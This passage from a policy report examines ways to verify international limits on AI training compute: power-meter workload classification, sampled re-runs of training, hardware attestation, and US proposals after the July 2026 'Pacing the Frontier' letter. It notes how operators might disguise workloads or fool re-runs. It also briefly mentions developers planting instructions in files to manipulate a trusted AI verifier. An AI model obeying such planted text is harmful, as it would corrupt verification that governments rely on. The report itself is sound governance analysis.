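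| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power probe on one H200; 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | 97 per cent classified correctly | At least 99 per cent caught for three disguises; 48 to 88 per cent for a fourth, or at least 98 with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters; 93 training, 40 inference and 19 non-AI workloads | Not reported separately | 98.2 per cent average accuracy across 20 types of disguise; about 43 per cent on the hardest |

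These results are encouraging, particularly because Scher and Thiergart had thought such classification would probably be difficult, though perhaps feasible, against a well-resourced state. But nobody has tested the power meter on a real data centre with thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues note that it detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm also triggers it. In their model of a mixed site, the main job has 90 per cent of the AI load, but a smaller run among larger jobs may be harder to find. The method also reveals little about a site that openly does both training and inference, because it can indicate that training is taking place but not how large the model is.

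Suppliers have good reason to prefer a meter that takes a few readings a second for a whole building. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded ten million readings a second, and they cite research in which similar physical signals revealed a model's design, its trained parameters or a user's text. The slower meter would expose much less, and inspectors would not have to touch the servers.

### Re-running declared work

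Inspectors could check a declaration more directly by repeating part of the work. A check of a training run might go as follows:

1. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used in between. It gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which prevents it from changing the file later but does not reveal the contents.
2. The inspectors choose an interval at random.
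3. The developer loads the files for that interval into a small, secure data centre, which repeats the calculation.
4. The secure data centre reports whether the result matches the next saved copy.

The Institute for Progress compares re-running a sample of the declared training intervals to a tax audit, where the authorities check only some receipts. A small sample is enough to detect large deceptions. If 200 of 1,000 declared intervals are false, inspectors who re-run 50 are almost certain to find at least one. If only ten are false, their chance is about 40 per cent, and they would have to re-run about 260 intervals to raise it to 95 per cent. Re-running about a quarter of a frontier training run would be extremely expensive.

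If a partial re-run matches the declared results, it shows that the declared work is genuine, but not that it was the only work. Inspectors therefore have to add up the chip-hours the declared work needed and compare the total with the chip-hours available, using power meters as a check. An operator could claim that its software is slower than it is and use the spare time for something else. To prevent this, inspectors would need a good estimate of how fast the declared work should have run. Baker and colleagues list making this estimate as an open problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. Honest results may also differ slightly from the re-run, because chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next.

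The method exposes a developer's most valuable secrets to whoever controls the secure data centre. Both governments would have to trust it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Cloud providers can't access these files, so they would have to write the duty into their contracts with customers. A customer might choose a provider in a country without such inspections.

At sites that claim to run only finished models, inspectors could use a physical restriction instead. Chips training a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot exchanges only text with its users. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside, so that it can answer users but can't take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. The cloud provider could no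 longer switch these chips to training when demand changed.

### Hardware that confirms a fact without revealing the rest

Protected hardware might remove the need to show anyone the code. Nvidia's chips already have a basic version, which the company calls Confidential Computing. A system that reported the size of a training run could use the same kind of secret key as location verification:

1. When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, including a small program for counting operations that both governments have approved.
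2. The training run takes place in a sealed part of the chip, where the operator can't alter the count.
3. At the end, the chip signs a short statement containing the fingerprint and the answer, such as "fewer than 10²⁵ operations".
4. The inspectors check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved program.

They learn that the run was below 10²⁵ FLOP, and nothing about the model or its training data. A real run would use thousands of chips, so the system would also have to add up their counts without missing any or counting the same work twice.

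The inspecting government and the host government distrust the hardware for different reasons. The inspecting government worries that the operator has extracted the key and can sign false statements. The host worries that the sealed part has a hidden channel through which the inspectors can copy its models. If China relied on Nvidia chips, it would have to believe that no US agency had a copy of the keys or had asked for a secret weakness. The United States would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips. Checking a signature cannot settle a dispute about who made the chip and how, because a signature proves only that something with the right key produced it.

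Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides inspect openly published designs and compare them with scans of finished chips, but nobody yet has a reliable way to do this for chips with billions of parts. They also consider separate devices that both governments would build or examine, then attach to the network between existing chips. This would avoid replacing every chip, but the strongest versions would require new equipment around the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one such device in less than two years. In 2026, the Institute for Progress still described the field as in its infancy, with barely 50 people working on it.

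The Institute also describes a more speculative option, in which an AI system that both sides trust reads the secret files, answers one agreed question and erases its memory. A developer could plant instructions in the files to manipulate the answer, and the Institute expects a constant contest between such tricks and the defences against them.

### The July 2026 letter and the plan for a verifiable data centre

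On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", that is, to control how fast AI systems take over AI research. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures the next day. Willison (2026) gives 1,324 and names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. OpenAI itself said it hoped to contribute to such work under the government's leadership, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

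The letter does not set a limit on training or describe how anyone would check one. The Institute for Progress criticised the letter as vague and proposed 23 measures, several on verification. The institute wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to lead a consortium together with industry. The consortium would decide what governments need to verify and by when, pay research teams and advise US diplomats.

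Researchers would first need hardware they are allowed to tamper with. An advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, so the Institute estimates that an ideal test cluster would cost tens of millions of dollars. Chip companies and cloud providers would donate much of the equipment.

The Institute also proposes a contest in which each team runs a small cluster under a mock agreement, such as a ban on training. Teams would win prizes for breaking the agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken it. This would address the main weakness of the power tests, which is that the researchers had to invent the disguises themselves. The Institute admits that a contest could not reproduce everything a real intelligence service might do, such as blackmailing an employee or altering the hardware before delivery.

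The consortium would then combine the successful parts in a fully verifiable data centre. It would have to show that the parts work together on frontier models at a reasonable cost, and intelligence agencies would try to defeat them. The Institute expects this to take a series of pilot projects but gives no cost estimate or completion date.

An obvious flaw in the plan as a confidence-building measure is that foreign governments may distrust verification technology that the US government helped to develop. The Institute acknowledges this in a footnote and says that those governments would ideally take part in the research, or at least be able to observe it, but it puts speed first. The time saved may be lost if Chinese engineers later refuse devices they had no chance to examine.

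The White House does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter, and no federal agency has announced the consortium or the data centre. Official policy since July has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord promising safety policies, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). President Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force, whose report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in early February 2027. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration has not published its framework for testing new models, so outsiders can't see what standards the companies must meet.

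CAISI, renamed CAISSI to match the government's use of "super intelligence", faces questions about its independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the government recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. A foreign government would have more reason to doubt the centre's technical findings if it thought the White House could influence them.

### Cost, espionage and the time needed to prepare

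Cost is a weak objection to declarations, meters and research. A $50 million test cluster would be less than 0.01 per cent of the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026. Cost is a much stronger objection to the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, ending the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They think the risk of human extinction justifies this. Readers who consider that risk remote will disagree, but they could still support counting chips.

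Espionage is a more serious problem because inspections give outsiders a legitimate reason to enter. Sealed hardware and limits on where inspectors go and what their instruments record would reduce the risk. But the Institute for Progress notes that some verification devices could give attackers a way in, so a data centre may not be able to have both full verifiability and the highest level of security. Governments could reasonably exclude military sites and still exchange totals for commercial ones. The exclusion would have to be narrow, or a state could move its most worrying work into the excluded sites.

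Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and they urge caution with devices that could switch off chips as well as observe them. They propose requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Leaving out the ability to switch off chips would be simpler for a confidence-building measure.

The last objection is that the technology will arrive too late. The Institute estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability may be falling at least tenfold a year. If so, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in two years. The invented country could then train it in secret with 325 unaccounted-for H100s instead of 32,500. Accounts accurate enough to rule out a secret frontier model this year would by then be far too crude to rule out an equally capable one.

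Scher and Thiergart reply that physical access can often replace missing technology. Within months, governments that were frightened enough could send people to count chips, install cameras and monitor the cables. This is true, but inspectors who arrived in a crisis would have no reliable initial chip count to check against, because nobody would have recorded which chips had already been sold, scrapped or moved. Suppliers could start keeping those records now, and would not have to show them to a foreign government until their own government had agreed to an exchange.
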